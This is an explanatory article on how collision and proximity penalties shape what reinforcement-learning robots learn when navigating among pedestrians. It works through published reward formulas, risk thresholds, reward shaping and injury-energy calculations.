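# Penalties for collisions and near misses in robots that learn to move among people

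## How a robot learns from penalties, and the standard reward for moving among people

Mobile robots have worked among the public since the late 1990s, when RHINO and MINERVA guided visitors through museums in Germany and the United States. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules that such robots used to steer around people. Over the past decade, many researchers have turned to reinforcement learning instead. In this method, a robot tries out movements, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards movements that bring a higher total. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 systems that learn this way.

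The reward is a number, and a negative reward is a penalty. Most of what these robots learn about keeping clear of people comes from a collision penalty for touching someone and a proximity penalty for coming close without contact. Designers choose the size of both penalties. If the penalties are too small, the robot may cut people off or hit them, and if they are too large, it may stand in a corridor and never deliver anything.

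### One robot crossing a hall

For example, a robot might have to cross a hall eight metres wide to reach its goal while five people walk through. Four times a second, its computer receives a description of the scene, which gives each person's position, speed, direction and size, and the location of the goal. The computer then picks a speed and a heading. The learned rule that turns the description into a movement is called the policy. Each quarter-second is a step, and the robot receives a reward at each step. The whole run is an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, touches someone or runs out of time.

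Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the episode, discounted so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. If γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the robot maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With a factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.43 at the start to a robot that crosses in eight seconds, and 0.33 to one that takes ten and a half. Discounting therefore encourages the robot to reach the goal quickly. Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say explicitly that they use it in place of a small penalty for every step.

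Many of these systems learn a value function, which estimates the discounted total of future rewards from any scene. The robot uses an internal model to predict the scene that would follow each available movement, adds the immediate reward to that scene's discounted value, and chooses the movement with the highest sum. Other systems adjust the policy directly. The difference matters little for penalty design, since both kinds of system learn from the same rewards.

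A robot must make many mistakes to learn this way. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a system called SARL over 10,000 episodes. SARL chose half its movements at random at first, and still chose one in ten at random during the last 5,000 episodes. Nobody could run this training in a real hall, but in simulation it took about ten hours on a desktop processor. Even in simulation, trial and error alone would not have been enough. Everett and colleagues point out that an untrained robot almost never reaches the goal by chance, so it almost never receives a positive reward. The usual remedy is to begin with imitation. SARL copied 3,000 demonstrations from a conventional steering program before it started to learn from rewards.

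### The people in the simulator

What a robot learns about people therefore depends on how the simulated people behave. In most simulators, which are two-dimensional, each person is a disc that moves towards a goal. Kabir and Mysorewala name CrowdNav, the simulator that came with SARL, as part of the most popular set-up. Its settings also appear in *RelationalGraphLearning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020), later code by SARL's first author and others. Five people start on a circle of 4 m radius, and each heads for the opposite side. Everyone has a radius of 0.3 m and a preferred speed of 1 m/s. The simulation advances in quarter-second steps, with a limit of 30 seconds.

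Most simulated pedestrians follow one of two models. In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each person takes the collision-free velocity closest to the one they would prefer, assuming everyone else does the same. In the social force model, the goal attracts each person while obstacles and other people repel them. The simulator *Social Navigation PyEnvs* offers several variants of the social force model, including a "headed" version that accounts for the direction a person is facing. Both models use hand-written rules, and their pedestrians don't get startled, look at phones or test whether the robot will stop. Kabir and Mysorewala consider this lack of realism CrowdNav's main limitation.

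Designers of a simulation also choose whether the simulated people react to the robot, which matters a good deal for penalties. If people do react, a robot can learn to drive straight on and let the crowd part. In the invisible-robot setting, people react only to one another, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. Chen and colleagues tested SARL in both settings, with 500 random runs each. When ORCA steered the robot, it reached the goal in 99% of runs with people who could react to it and in 43% with people who could not. The rate was lower in the second case because ORCA assumes that people will also move to avoid the robot. SARL reached the goal without a collision in every run of the invisible setting.

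### The standard reward

Most of this work inherits its reward from one paper. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a system called CADRL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SARL, from a group in Lausanne, took the reward over two years later. (The first authors are different people, Yu Fan Chen and Changan Chen.) At each step the robot receives

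- 1 if it has reached its goal,
- −0.25 if it is touching someone,
- a smaller penalty if the gap to the nearest person is under 0.2 m,
- 0 otherwise.

The gap is the distance between the edges of the two discs, so if each has a radius of 0.3 m, a 0.2 m gap puts their centres 0.8 m apart. The 0.2 m threshold is the discomfort distance.

Published versions of the formula for the smaller penalty disagree on a sign. CADRL's equation prints it as −0.1 − d/2, where d is the gap in metres. That gives a penalty of 0.125 at a gap of 5 cm and 0.195 at 19 cm, so a robot already inside the band would lose less by moving closer. SARL's formula is presented as following CADRL's but has a plus sign, −0.1 + d/2, which makes the penalty fall smoothly to zero at 0.2 m. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019) also uses the plus sign,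 and all three of its authors had worked on CADRL. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. CADRL's published results can't confirm this, because the average smallest gap in its two-robot tests was 0.199 m, and a robot that stops just short of the band gets no penalty under either sign.

The 2018 paper by the same three MIT authors has the plus sign but uses a slope of 0.05 instead of the 0.5 in the others. With that slope, the penalty hardly changes across the band and then drops abruptly to zero at its edge. The 0.05 may be a misplaced decimal point, but anyone who copies the equation will get a different reward.

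| Source | Contact | Penalty term per step, gap d under 0.2 m | At 5 cm | At 19 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL, Chen and colleagues | −0.25 | −0.1 − d/2 | −0.125 | −0.195 |
| Everett and colleagues, 2018 | −0.25 | −0.1 + 0.05d | −0.0975 | −0.0905 |
| SARL, Chen and colleagues | −0.25 | −0.1 + d/2 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Everett and colleagues, 2019 | −0.25 | −0.1 + d/2 | −0.075 | −0.005 |

Researchers still use this form of reward. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, October 2026) trains a robot to steer directly from laser range readings, and the core of its reward is recognisably CADRL's. The robot gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for contact with a person or 0.05 for contact with an obstacle. When its distance d from a person is below 0.2 m, it loses (0.2 − d) × 0.25 /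 2 at each step, where 0.25 is the length of a step in seconds. The reward also includes a small bonus for progress towards the goal and a small penalty for fast turning. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (September 2026) uses CADRL itself as the expert whose behaviour new policies imitate.

If the 2026 robot passes a person at a gap of 5 cm and stays that close for one second, the penalty is (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.25 / 2 = 0.01875 per step, or 0.075 over four steps. Reaching the goal earns 1, so before discounting, the robot loses less than a tenth of that reward for passing at a distance most people would find alarming. Even at a gap of almost nothing, the penalty is only 0.1 per second, so the robot would have to stay that close for five seconds to match the penalty for one collision.

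The step length in that formula changes the reward a lot, but SARL's printed equation omits it. With quarter-second steps, the printed version applies a penalty of 0.075 four times in the same second, for a total of 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 penalty for hitting the person. CADRL judged each movement over a full second, so the issue did not arise. The 2020 code lists a discomfort factor of 0.5, a distance of 0.2 m and a step of 0.25 seconds, the same three numbers that the 2026 formula multiplies together. The name "SARL reward" can therefore refer to two rewards whose proximity penalties differ fourfold, so comparing papers that use it requires checking which version each one ran.

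In most simulators, including *gym-collision-avoidance* according to its documentation, a collision also ends the episode, so the robot loses the goal reward as well as receiving the penalty. Five seconds from the goal, at a discount of 0.9 per second, the lost reward is worth 0.59, more than twice the −0.25 penalty. This may be part of why such a mild penalty works. Chen and colleagues removed the proximity penalty for the invisible setting, so SARL's collision-free record in those 500 runs came from only the flat collision penalty and the lost goal reward.

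### What designers add to it

With the basic reward alone, CADRL's simulated robots often drove straight for the goal and left the other robot to give way. CADRL therefore subtracts a further 0.1 during training whenever one robot arrives with less than a second's delay while the other is delayed by more than two seconds. The paper calls this change crucial for discouraging aggressive behaviour.

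A year later, *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) added a penalty for breaking the conventions of walking on the right. The robot lost reward whenever another agent stood in zones around it that corresponded to passing, overtaking or crossing on the wrong side. Training settled within 700 episodes. With zones 30% smaller it took 1,250, and larger zones could prevent it from settling. Once training settled, zone size made little difference to the robot's behaviour, because a robot that follows the conventions never has other agents in those zones.

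Kabir and Mysorewala give the best overview of what is common. They report that every work they cover has an arrival reward, a collision penalty and a penalty for uncomfortable distance. This claim deserves some caution, because they define socially aware navigation as requiring all three, and SARL's own invisible-setting experiments dropped the third. Other terms seem much rarer. They cite four works as examples of a collision penalty that depends on what the robot hits, four for a penalty for exceeding a time limit, eight for penalties for entering marked zones around people, and eight for rewards for progress towards the goal. These citations are only examples, so they suggest that the terms are rare but don't show how rare.

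### How researchers score the result

The usual scores are the success, collision and timeout rates, which are the shares of test runs in which the robot reaches the goal, collides, or runs out of time. About a third of the papers that Kabir and Mysorewala surveyed also report the time taken to reach the goal. To measure closeness, Chen and colleagues use the share of time the robot spends within 0.2 m of somebody. When people could react to the robot, this was 10% for CADRL and 2% for SARL.

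None of these measures is enough on its own to judge a method. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested ten methods in cluttered halls with people who did react to the robot, and the rate of collisions with people ranged only from 0 to 1.1%, which barely separates the methods. The Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that doesn't learn, would rank first on collisions alone because it never hit anything. But it ran out of time in 32% of runs and was the worst of the ten at keeping 0.5 m away from people.

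The survey found that 65% of papers report a success rate, 57% a collision rate, and 30% a separation distance. Only 11.7% report a timeout rate, although timeouts are the most direct sign that a robot has become too timid to finish.

### What the standard reward leaves open

The standard reward gives every collision the same penalty, however severe. These simulators register a collision when two discs overlap, and the robot loses 0.25 whether it brushes someone's sleeve or hits a child at full speed. The 2026 reward uses different penalties for hitting people and hitting obstacles, but it presents the tenfold ratio between them without deriving it and ignores speed. Nobody carefully tuned the original figure either; Everett and colleagues write that optimising values such as −0.25 "is left for future work". Some later experiments do vary the penalty according to who or what is hit, or by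 speed.

Researchers are equally unsettled on how close is too close. CADRL's equation uses 0.2 m without citing any study of people, and that figure is still in use ten years later. Van Der Meer and colleagues penalise their robot for coming within 0.2 m of a person, but evaluate it on how much of its path stays more than 0.5 m from everyone. Travelling between those two distances therefore lowers the robot's score in evaluation but brings no penalty in training. Other researchers have tried quite different formulas for closeness, some based on more than distance.

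Penalties can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that stands still in open space receives 0 at every step, which is worse than arriving but better than a collision. Discounting encourages it to hurry only to the extent that it expects to arrive. In a dense crowd, where every path carries some risk, waiting can look like the best option, and larger penalties make it look better. Chen and colleagues show a mild case in which a rival learned policy slowed almost to a halt for four seconds to let a crowd clear, while SARL found a gap through the middle. Both had trained on the same reward, so the size of the penalty can't fully explain why a robot is timid.

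## What the size and shape of a penalty lead a robot to prefer

A reward is a formula, so designers can calculate some of its effects before they train a robot. They compare the total reward that two behaviours would earn on average. Saying that a robot prefers one behaviour means only that its total is higher, so successful training would produce it. These calculations rest on simplifying assumptions, but they take little effort and have revealed serious mistakes in published rewards.

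### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a robot stands in front of a dense crowd and has two options. It can go ahead, and then it either collides, with probability p, or reaches its goal. Or it can wait until time runs out. Call the goal reward G, the size of the collision penalty C, and the payoff for running out of time T, which is usually zero or negative. Without discounting, going ahead earns (1 − p)G − pC on average, and waiting earns T. Going ahead is therefore better whenever

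p < (G − T) / (G + C).

The standard reward has G = 1, C = 0.25 and T = 0, which puts the threshold at 1/1.25, or 0.8. Setting off therefore beats staying put even if the robot would hit someone on three tries out of four. With 10 for the goal and −20 for a collision, the threshold falls to one third. With 50 for the goal and −50 for both a collision and a timeout, it is 1, so the robot should set off however likely a collision is. The same happens with any goal reward if the penalties for a timeout and a collision are equal, because a robot that would otherwise time out risks nothing by moving. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists a published driving reward of this kind, with 100 for the goal and −50 for a collision or a timeout.

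Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Only the ratios between rewards and penalties matter, so a penalty of 50 may be no harsher than a penalty of 1. A designer can also choose an acceptable collision risk, p, and calculate the penalty as C = (G − T)/p − G, where G is the reward for reaching the goal and T is the reward for timing out. If the goal is worth 1 and a timeout nothing, a robot that should give up rather than accept a 1% chance of hitting someone needs a penalty of 99, about 400 times the standard penalty.

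SARL completed 500 test runs without a collision, even though its reward has a threshold of 0.8. This can happen because the formula assumes the robot's only options are a risky crossing or giving up. If a safe path exists and takes no longer, any collision penalty above zero makes the safe path the better choice. The size of the penalty matters when the safe option has a drawback, usually that it takes longer.

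Discounting makes that time reduce the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is eight seconds away, a collision would come after four seconds, the time limit is 30 seconds and the discount factor is 0.9 per second. The goal reward then counts for 43% of its full value, the collision penalty for 66% and a timeout penalty for 4%. The table gives, for each alternative, the collision probability below which going ahead at once is better. In the last column, the robot can wait four seconds for the crowd to clear and then cross with no risk of collision.

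| Goal / collision / timeout | Better than never crossing, no discounting | Better than never crossing, discounted | Better than waiting 4 s for a clear path, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −0.25 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| +10 / −20 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| +50 / −50 / −50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Discounting lowers the thresholds because the collision would come sooner than the goal. The drop is largest for the third reward, where a timeout penalty of 50 shrinks to about 2 when it is 30 seconds away. The last column is probably the closest to what a delivery robot faces, and it is still alarming because, under the standard reward, the robot would accept a one-in-four chance of hitting someone to save four seconds. Without discounting or any other penalty for delay, the robot would always wait.

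A cost for every step works like a timeout penalty that grows with the time limit. Knox and colleagues examined one such reward, by Isele and colleagues, for a car crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Without the step cost, the threshold would be 1/11, or 9%. With it, a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 and a car that crosses in four seconds loses 0.2, which raises the threshold to 16.5%. In Isele's scenarios with a 60-second limit, the threshold is 35% if crossing still takes four seconds, although the collision penalty is the same.

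If the total penalty for waiting is larger than the penalty for a collision, the threshold passes 1 and the best choice is to crash on purpose. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) illustrates this with a car stuck behind an obstacle that never moves. A human driver would wait, but the car's waiting penalty can build up until it exceeds the collision penalty. With Isele's reward, that would take 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, so the time limits end each run before the problem appears.

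Rewards for progress towards the goal also raise the threshold, and often by more. *HEIGHT* (2024), a navigation system for crowded and cramped spaces, gives 20 for the goal, −20 for a collision and 4 for each metre gained. The goal and collision terms alone put the threshold at 0.5. Over an eight-metre crossing, though, the progress reward adds about 32 to a successful run and 16 to one that ends in a collision halfway. The totals become 52 and −4, against roughly 0 for standing still, and the threshold rises to 0.93. A robot that covers more than five metres before it hits someone finishes with a positive total. (These figures leave out discounting and HEIGHT's small step cost.)

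### What happened when researchers checked published rewards

Knox and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to test published rewards. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely, often writing to the authors for details missing from the papers. For each reward, they compared three imaginary drives in which the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would rank the crash last.

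Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked, usually because the reward for moving was large. One gave a car travelling at 5 m/s 5 points every tenth of a second and took away 10 for a collision, so a collision cancelled the points from a fifth of a second of driving. Half a trip followed by a crash earned about 600 points, while staying parked lost 50. Another of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say the standards of real roads should not apply to it.

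The two rewards that ranked the drives correctly were Isele's and that of LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The researchers calculated how often a car could crash under each reward before staying parked scored better. The limit was 16.5% of trips for Isele's reward and 3.8% for LeTS-Drive's. (The 3.8% follows from the full formula, which gives about −2,342 for a LeTS-Drive crash. The paper prints a total of −515.71, which omits the speed term.) The trips were short, so these rates amount to one crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km. The researchers also roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have scored better by driving than by staying parked.

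The exact figures depend on guesses about trip length and speed, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all of these papers used in training. A factor of 2,000 is large enough to tolerate large errors from these assumptions. The figures don't apply to a delivery robot, which is slower and lighter than a car, but the same test can be run on one using only the reward, the time limit and a typical route.

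### Penalties that grow with impact speed

Flat collision penalties ignore severity, a weakness that Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, also find in rewards for self-driving cars. The weakness is clearest when a collision is unavoidable. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs a metre to stop, so if someone steps out half a metre ahead, it will hit them whatever it does. Full braking cuts the impact speed from 2 to 1.4 m/s, which halves the energy, and delays the impact by about 0.04 seconds. At a discount of 0.9 per second, this delay reduces a flat penalty of 0.25 by about 0.001. A small step cost or a penalty for jerky movement could easily outweigh that, and the robot would then earn a higher reward by not braking.

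*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) gives this reason for making a car's collision penalty depend on speed. Speed squared is the natural choice because kinetic energy grows in proportion to it. Under steady braking, speed squared also falls by the same amount over every metre, so each metre of braking reduces the penalty by the same amount, however late the braking starts.

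A robot rarely knows that a collision is certain, and as long as braking might still prevent one, even a flat penalty favours braking. But a flat penalty gives the robot no reason to keep braking hard through the last fraction of a second before impact, or to drive more slowly where someone might step out too late for it to avoid them.

A penalty that depends only on speed squared barely discourages slow contact. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the penalty is 10v², with v in metres per second. At 1 m/s the penalty for a collision is 10, and the threshold for going ahead is a collision probability of 0.5. At 0.1 m/s the penalty is 0.1, and the threshold rises to 0.99. This should lead the robot to creep forward and push when a crowd has no gaps. Losing the goal reward still makes contact much worse than a clean crossing, but it doesn't deter the robot when it sees no clean crossing and is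 choosing between contact and waiting.

The usual solution is to add a constant to the penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues present the form −x(v² + 0.5), which comes from LeTS-Drive. Even the gentlest touch then brings a penalty of at least 0.5x, and a collision at 2 m/s brings one of 4.5x.

In a simple model, the fixed part of a collision penalty influences whether the robot goes at all, and the part that grows with speed influences how fast it goes. Suppose that every metre travelled among people carries the same small chance h of a collision, whatever the speed, and that every second carries a penalty of c. If a collision at speed v carries a penalty of a + bv², the average penalty per metre is c/v + h(a + bv²). The speed that minimises this is the cube root of c/(2hb), which doesn't depend on the fixed part a. Because of the cube root, b has only a weak effect on speed, and halving the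 robot's speed takes an eightfold increase in b. In reality, a slower robot has more time to react, so its chance of a collision per metre is probably lower, and the fixed part would then encourage slowness too.

Adding a fixed part leaves several problems unsolved, including how to balance it against the speed part. Chae and colleagues use a penalty of 100 + 0.01v², so at 60 km/h the speed part comes to only 2.8. Their reward also penalises braking by at least 0.1 for each metre per second of speed lost. Below 5 m/s, slowing by another metre per second reduces the collision penalty by less than 0.1. In an unavoidable collision, the case that motivated the speed term, braking further below 5 m/s therefore lowers the total reward.

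The penalty also depends on whose speed the formula uses. LeTS-Drive uses the vehicle's own speed, which is reasonable for a car because it usually moves much faster than a pedestrian, but an indoor robot and a person often move at similar speeds. If someone walks briskly into a stationary robot, a formula based on the robot's speed gives the collision the smallest possible penalty. Relative speed describes the impact better, but using it penalizes the robot for a collision it may have been unable to prevent.

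Finally, judging a policy by its average penalty allows trade-offs that people might reject. Under v² + 0.5, nine of the gentlest contacts add up to the same penalty as one collision at 2 m/s, so a policy that replaces one such collision with eight of the gentlest contacts counts as an improvement. Whether the change is actually better depends on how injuries grow with speed and how people feel about being touched by a machine, neither of which can be determined from the formula.

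### Why a distance penalty favours hurrying past

Another problem with penalizing only collisions, Abouelazm and colleagues point out, is that a run full of near misses scores the same as one in which the robot stayed well clear. Proximity penalties are meant to fix this, but the standard one applies at every step, so its total depends on how long the robot stays close.

This means a robot can reduce its penalty by passing a person faster, although most people would surely rather have it slow down when it comes within a hand's width of them. If a robot passes a standing person at a gap of 5 cm and stays that close for one metre of its path, the 2026 version of the standard reward deducts 0.075 per second. The total penalty for the pass is 0.15 at 0.5 m/s, 0.075 at 1 m/s and 0.0375 at 2 m/s.

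The penalty also encourages the robot to keep further away. How strongly it does so depends on how much of the discounted goal reward a detour would lose. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9 per second, a robot eight seconds from its goal should accept a detour of up to 1.8 seconds to avoid one second at 5 cm from a person. Two seconds from the goal, it should accept only 0.9 seconds, because each second of delay then loses more of the reward. The incentive to hurry matters most where there is no room for a detour, as in corridors and doorways.

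A designer can change whether the robot prefers to hurry past people by making the penalty depend on speed as well. If the penalty per second is proportional to speed to the power k, the total penalty for a pass is proportional to speed to the power k − 1, because the time spent close is inversely proportional to speed. In the standard case, k = 0, a faster pass gets a smaller total penalty. With k = 1, speed makes no difference, and with k = 2, a slower pass gets a smaller penalty.

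*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its closeness penalty by (1 + v/vmax), where v is the robot's speed and vmax is its top speed, so the penalty at any given distance rises with speed. But the total over a whole pass is proportional to 1/v + 1/vmax, which falls as the robot speeds up because only the first term depends on v. The factor therefore weakens the incentive to hurry without reversing it. The table compares several factors, with the total penalty for a full-speed pass under the plain distance penalty set to 1.

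| Factor on the distance penalty | Quarter speed | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + v/vmax | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| v/vmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (v/vmax)² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 + 4(v/vmax)² | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The penalties in the rows without a constant drop to zero when the robot stops, so it could park 5 cm from someone's legs indefinitely without being penalised. The table doesn't show this drawback, but it is a good reason to keep the "1 +". With the constant included, the penalty favours a moderate speed only if the squared term is large enough. With a factor of 1 + b(v/vmax)², the speed with the lowest total penalty is vmax divided by the square root of b, which is full speed when b is 1 and half speed when b is 4.

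Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, use the same calculation for a different purpose. Walking at speed v, in metres per second, uses about 2.23 + 1.26v² watts per kilogram of body weight. Over a fixed distance, a slow walker uses more energy on the constant part because the walk takes longer, and a fast walker uses more on the part that rises with speed. The pace that uses the least energy is the square root of 2.23/1.26, or 1.33 m/s, which is close to the speed people choose.

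All of this assumes the person is standing still. When a robot overtakes someone, the time it spends alongside depends on the difference between their speeds, so the incentive to hurry is much stronger. If the person is walking at 1 m/s, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s takes five seconds to gain a metre on them, while one moving at 1.5 m/s takes two. Even if the penalty grows with the square of the robot's own speed, the total penalty for passing is lowest at twice the walker's speed. Basing the penalty on relative speed instead restores the k − 1 rule, because relative speed also determines how long the pass lasts.

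### Penalising a change in closeness

A designer can penalise the robot for getting closer to a person and reward it for moving away, instead of penalising closeness at every step. This is a form of reward shaping, which uses extra rewards to guide a robot during training. Shaping is known for its side effects. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known case from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

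Ng and colleagues proved which extra rewards are free of this danger. The designer can choose any function Φ (phi) that gives each scene a number, called its potential. At every step, the designer adds γΦ(next scene) − Φ(present scene) to the reward, where γ is now the discount factor per step. This addition does not change which policy is best.

The proof works by cancellation. For a run through scenes A, B and C, the first step adds γΦ(B) − Φ(A). The second adds γΦ(C) − Φ(B), which discounting multiplies by γ. The Φ(B) terms cancel, leaving γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A). In a run of any length, only the terms for the first and last scenes remain. The robot can't change the first scene, and the potential of the last must be zero by rule. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A cyclist trained with this kind of shaping would lose on the way back whatever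 it had gained on the way out.

By the same theorem, any addition of a different form can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this is true even if the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves.

HEIGHT's progress reward is an example of the rule about last scenes. It resembles a potential of −4 times the distance to the goal, but it isn't set to zero when a run ends. If it were, and there were no discounting, every run starting eight metres from the goal would collect 32 points from this reward, whether it ended at the goal, in a collision or at the time limit. The threshold would then return from 0.93 to 0.5.

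*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) puts a closeness cost into exactly the form the theorem requires. Provided the last scene also follows the rule, the closeness term can't make a robot freeze if freezing wasn't already the best policy, nor can it give the robot a lasting reason to keep its distance. It may well help the robot learn sooner that crowding people leads to collisions. A designer who wants the robot to stay further away than collision avoidance requires has to include that preference in the main reward or depart from the theorem's form.

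Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, depart from it in a small way that turns out to matter. They compute a closeness cost c between 0 and 1 from the positions of nearby people, and at each step the robot receives −L(cₜ − cₜ₋₁), with a weight L of 15. There is no γ inside the brackets. Adding up the discounted rewards of a run that starts in scene 0 and ends in scene N gives

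L·c₀ − L(1 − γ) × (c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … up to scene N − 1) − L·γᴺ⁻¹·c_N.

The robot can't influence the first term. The middle term is an ordinary closeness penalty, applied at every step, with a weight of L(1 − γ) instead of L. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, the weight is 0.15, a hundredth of the printed value.

If the closeness cost rises from 0 to 0.2 as the robot comes near someone, the robot loses 15 × 0.2 = 3. Four steps later it moves away and gets 3 back, worth 2.88 after discounting. Its net loss is 0.12, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. If it stays close for eight steps, the net loss is 0.23, so the robot still does better to hurry past. Soualhi and colleagues say that their term doesn't encourage the robot to stall where the closeness cost is high, and the algebra supports this, because staying there always increases the robot's loss. But the size of the loss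 depends on γ, which designers usually choose for other reasons. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would make the loss ten times smaller, and with no discounting it would vanish.

The last term matters when a run ends in a collision. In this reward, the closeness term doesn't apply to the final step, so the sum stops one scene earlier and the robot never regains the reward it lost by coming close. If the closeness cost is 0.2 just before a collision, this unrecovered loss adds about 3 to the stated collision penalty of 10. A robot whose goal is next to someone loses reward in the same way.

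### Why training may not find the best policy

These sums identify the policy with the highest total, but a robot may not learn that policy. This is the main objection to setting collision penalties as high as the risk formula suggests. Early in training, a robot that moves mostly crashes. If the penalty for crashing is very large, the robot may learn to stand still long before it is skilled enough to score higher by moving. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* raises this concern about large penalties in dense crowds.

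Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. A penalty low enough for a beginner is too low for a competent driver, and the reward should reflect what people want from the finished system. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the robot improves.

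Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained simulated pedestrians to save energy, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for collisions but no reward for progress. In all five test scenes, the pedestrians ended up standing still. They may never have discovered the goal, or discounting may have made the distant benefit of arriving worth less than the immediate effort of walking. To find out which, the researchers took pedestrians that had already learned to reach their goals and continued training them on energy use alone. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, they soon stopped walking, but without discounting they kept walking as before. Discounting therefore made the trained pedestrians stop, and a designer could have predicted this from the formula. Beginners have a further problem that can't be seen in the formula, because they lose reward on every failed attempt at walking and can reduce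 that loss at once by slowing down.

Sometimes the only obstacle to learning is that collisions are rare. Chae and colleagues found that their car had too few collisions in training to learn from them reliably, so they stored collisions in a separate memory and replayed some at every update. Training then settled after about 2,000 episodes, whereas with the same reward and no separate memory it kept fluctuating.

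## What injury research and crash tests say about collision severity

Designers who make a penalty grow with the square of speed assume that harm grows the same way, which injury research only partly supports. At the same speed, a robot can leave one person unhurt and break another's shin, depending on which part of the body it hits, how hard and sharp its surface is, and whether the person has room to move away.

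### How much energy goes into the body

When a robot runs into someone's leg, the two press together until they are moving at the same speed. Compression peaks at that moment, and the energy behind it is the energy that the motion has lost. If the robot has mass m_R, the body part has mass m_H and they approach at relative speed v, this energy is

E = ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. For example, a 20 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 10 J of kinetic energy. If it hits a stationary lower leg of 13 kg, momentum is conserved, so both end up moving at 20/33, or 0.61 m/s, with a combined kinetic energy of 6.1 J. The other 3.9 J goes into compressing the leg and the robot's shell. At 2 m/s, the energy that goes into compression rises to 15.8 J.

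These masses come from *Crowd against the machine* (Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues, 2021), which used this energy to score collisions in a simulated crowd. Its body model assigns 4 kg to the feet, 13 kg to the lower legs and 24 kg to the upper legs, so the same robot at 1 m/s puts 1.7 J into a foot and 5.5 J into a thigh. The robot drove down a corridor of 50 to 350 people using each of three steering methods. Driving straight ahead caused 0.62 collisions per second, with an average energy of 4.1 J. The Dynamic Window Approach caused 0.61 per second at 3.7 J each, and a planner from the same family as ORCA caused 0.31 per second at 2.9 J each. Compared with driving straight ahead, the ORCA-family planner halved the collision rate but cut the total energy per second by 65%, a larger reduction that the collision rate alone would not show.

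The formula also shows that a robot's weight has a limited effect. Increasing it from 20 kg to 200 kg raises the energy put into a 13 kg leg only from 3.9 J to 6.1 J, because a heavy robot mostly pushes the leg out of the way.

The mass of the body part is the least certain number. International safety limits for industrial robots count a leg that a person is standing on as the full body mass of 75 kg, because it can't swing back. Using 75 kg instead of 13 kg raises the energy from 3.9 J to 7.9 J.

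### From pain thresholds to speed limits

Those safety limits are stated as forces and pressures, set separately for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces many of them to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are twice as high, except on the face, skull and forehead.

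A force limit becomes a speed limit by treating the flesh as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that is pushing back with force F stores F²/2k of energy. Setting this equal to ½μv² gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

v = F / √(kμ).

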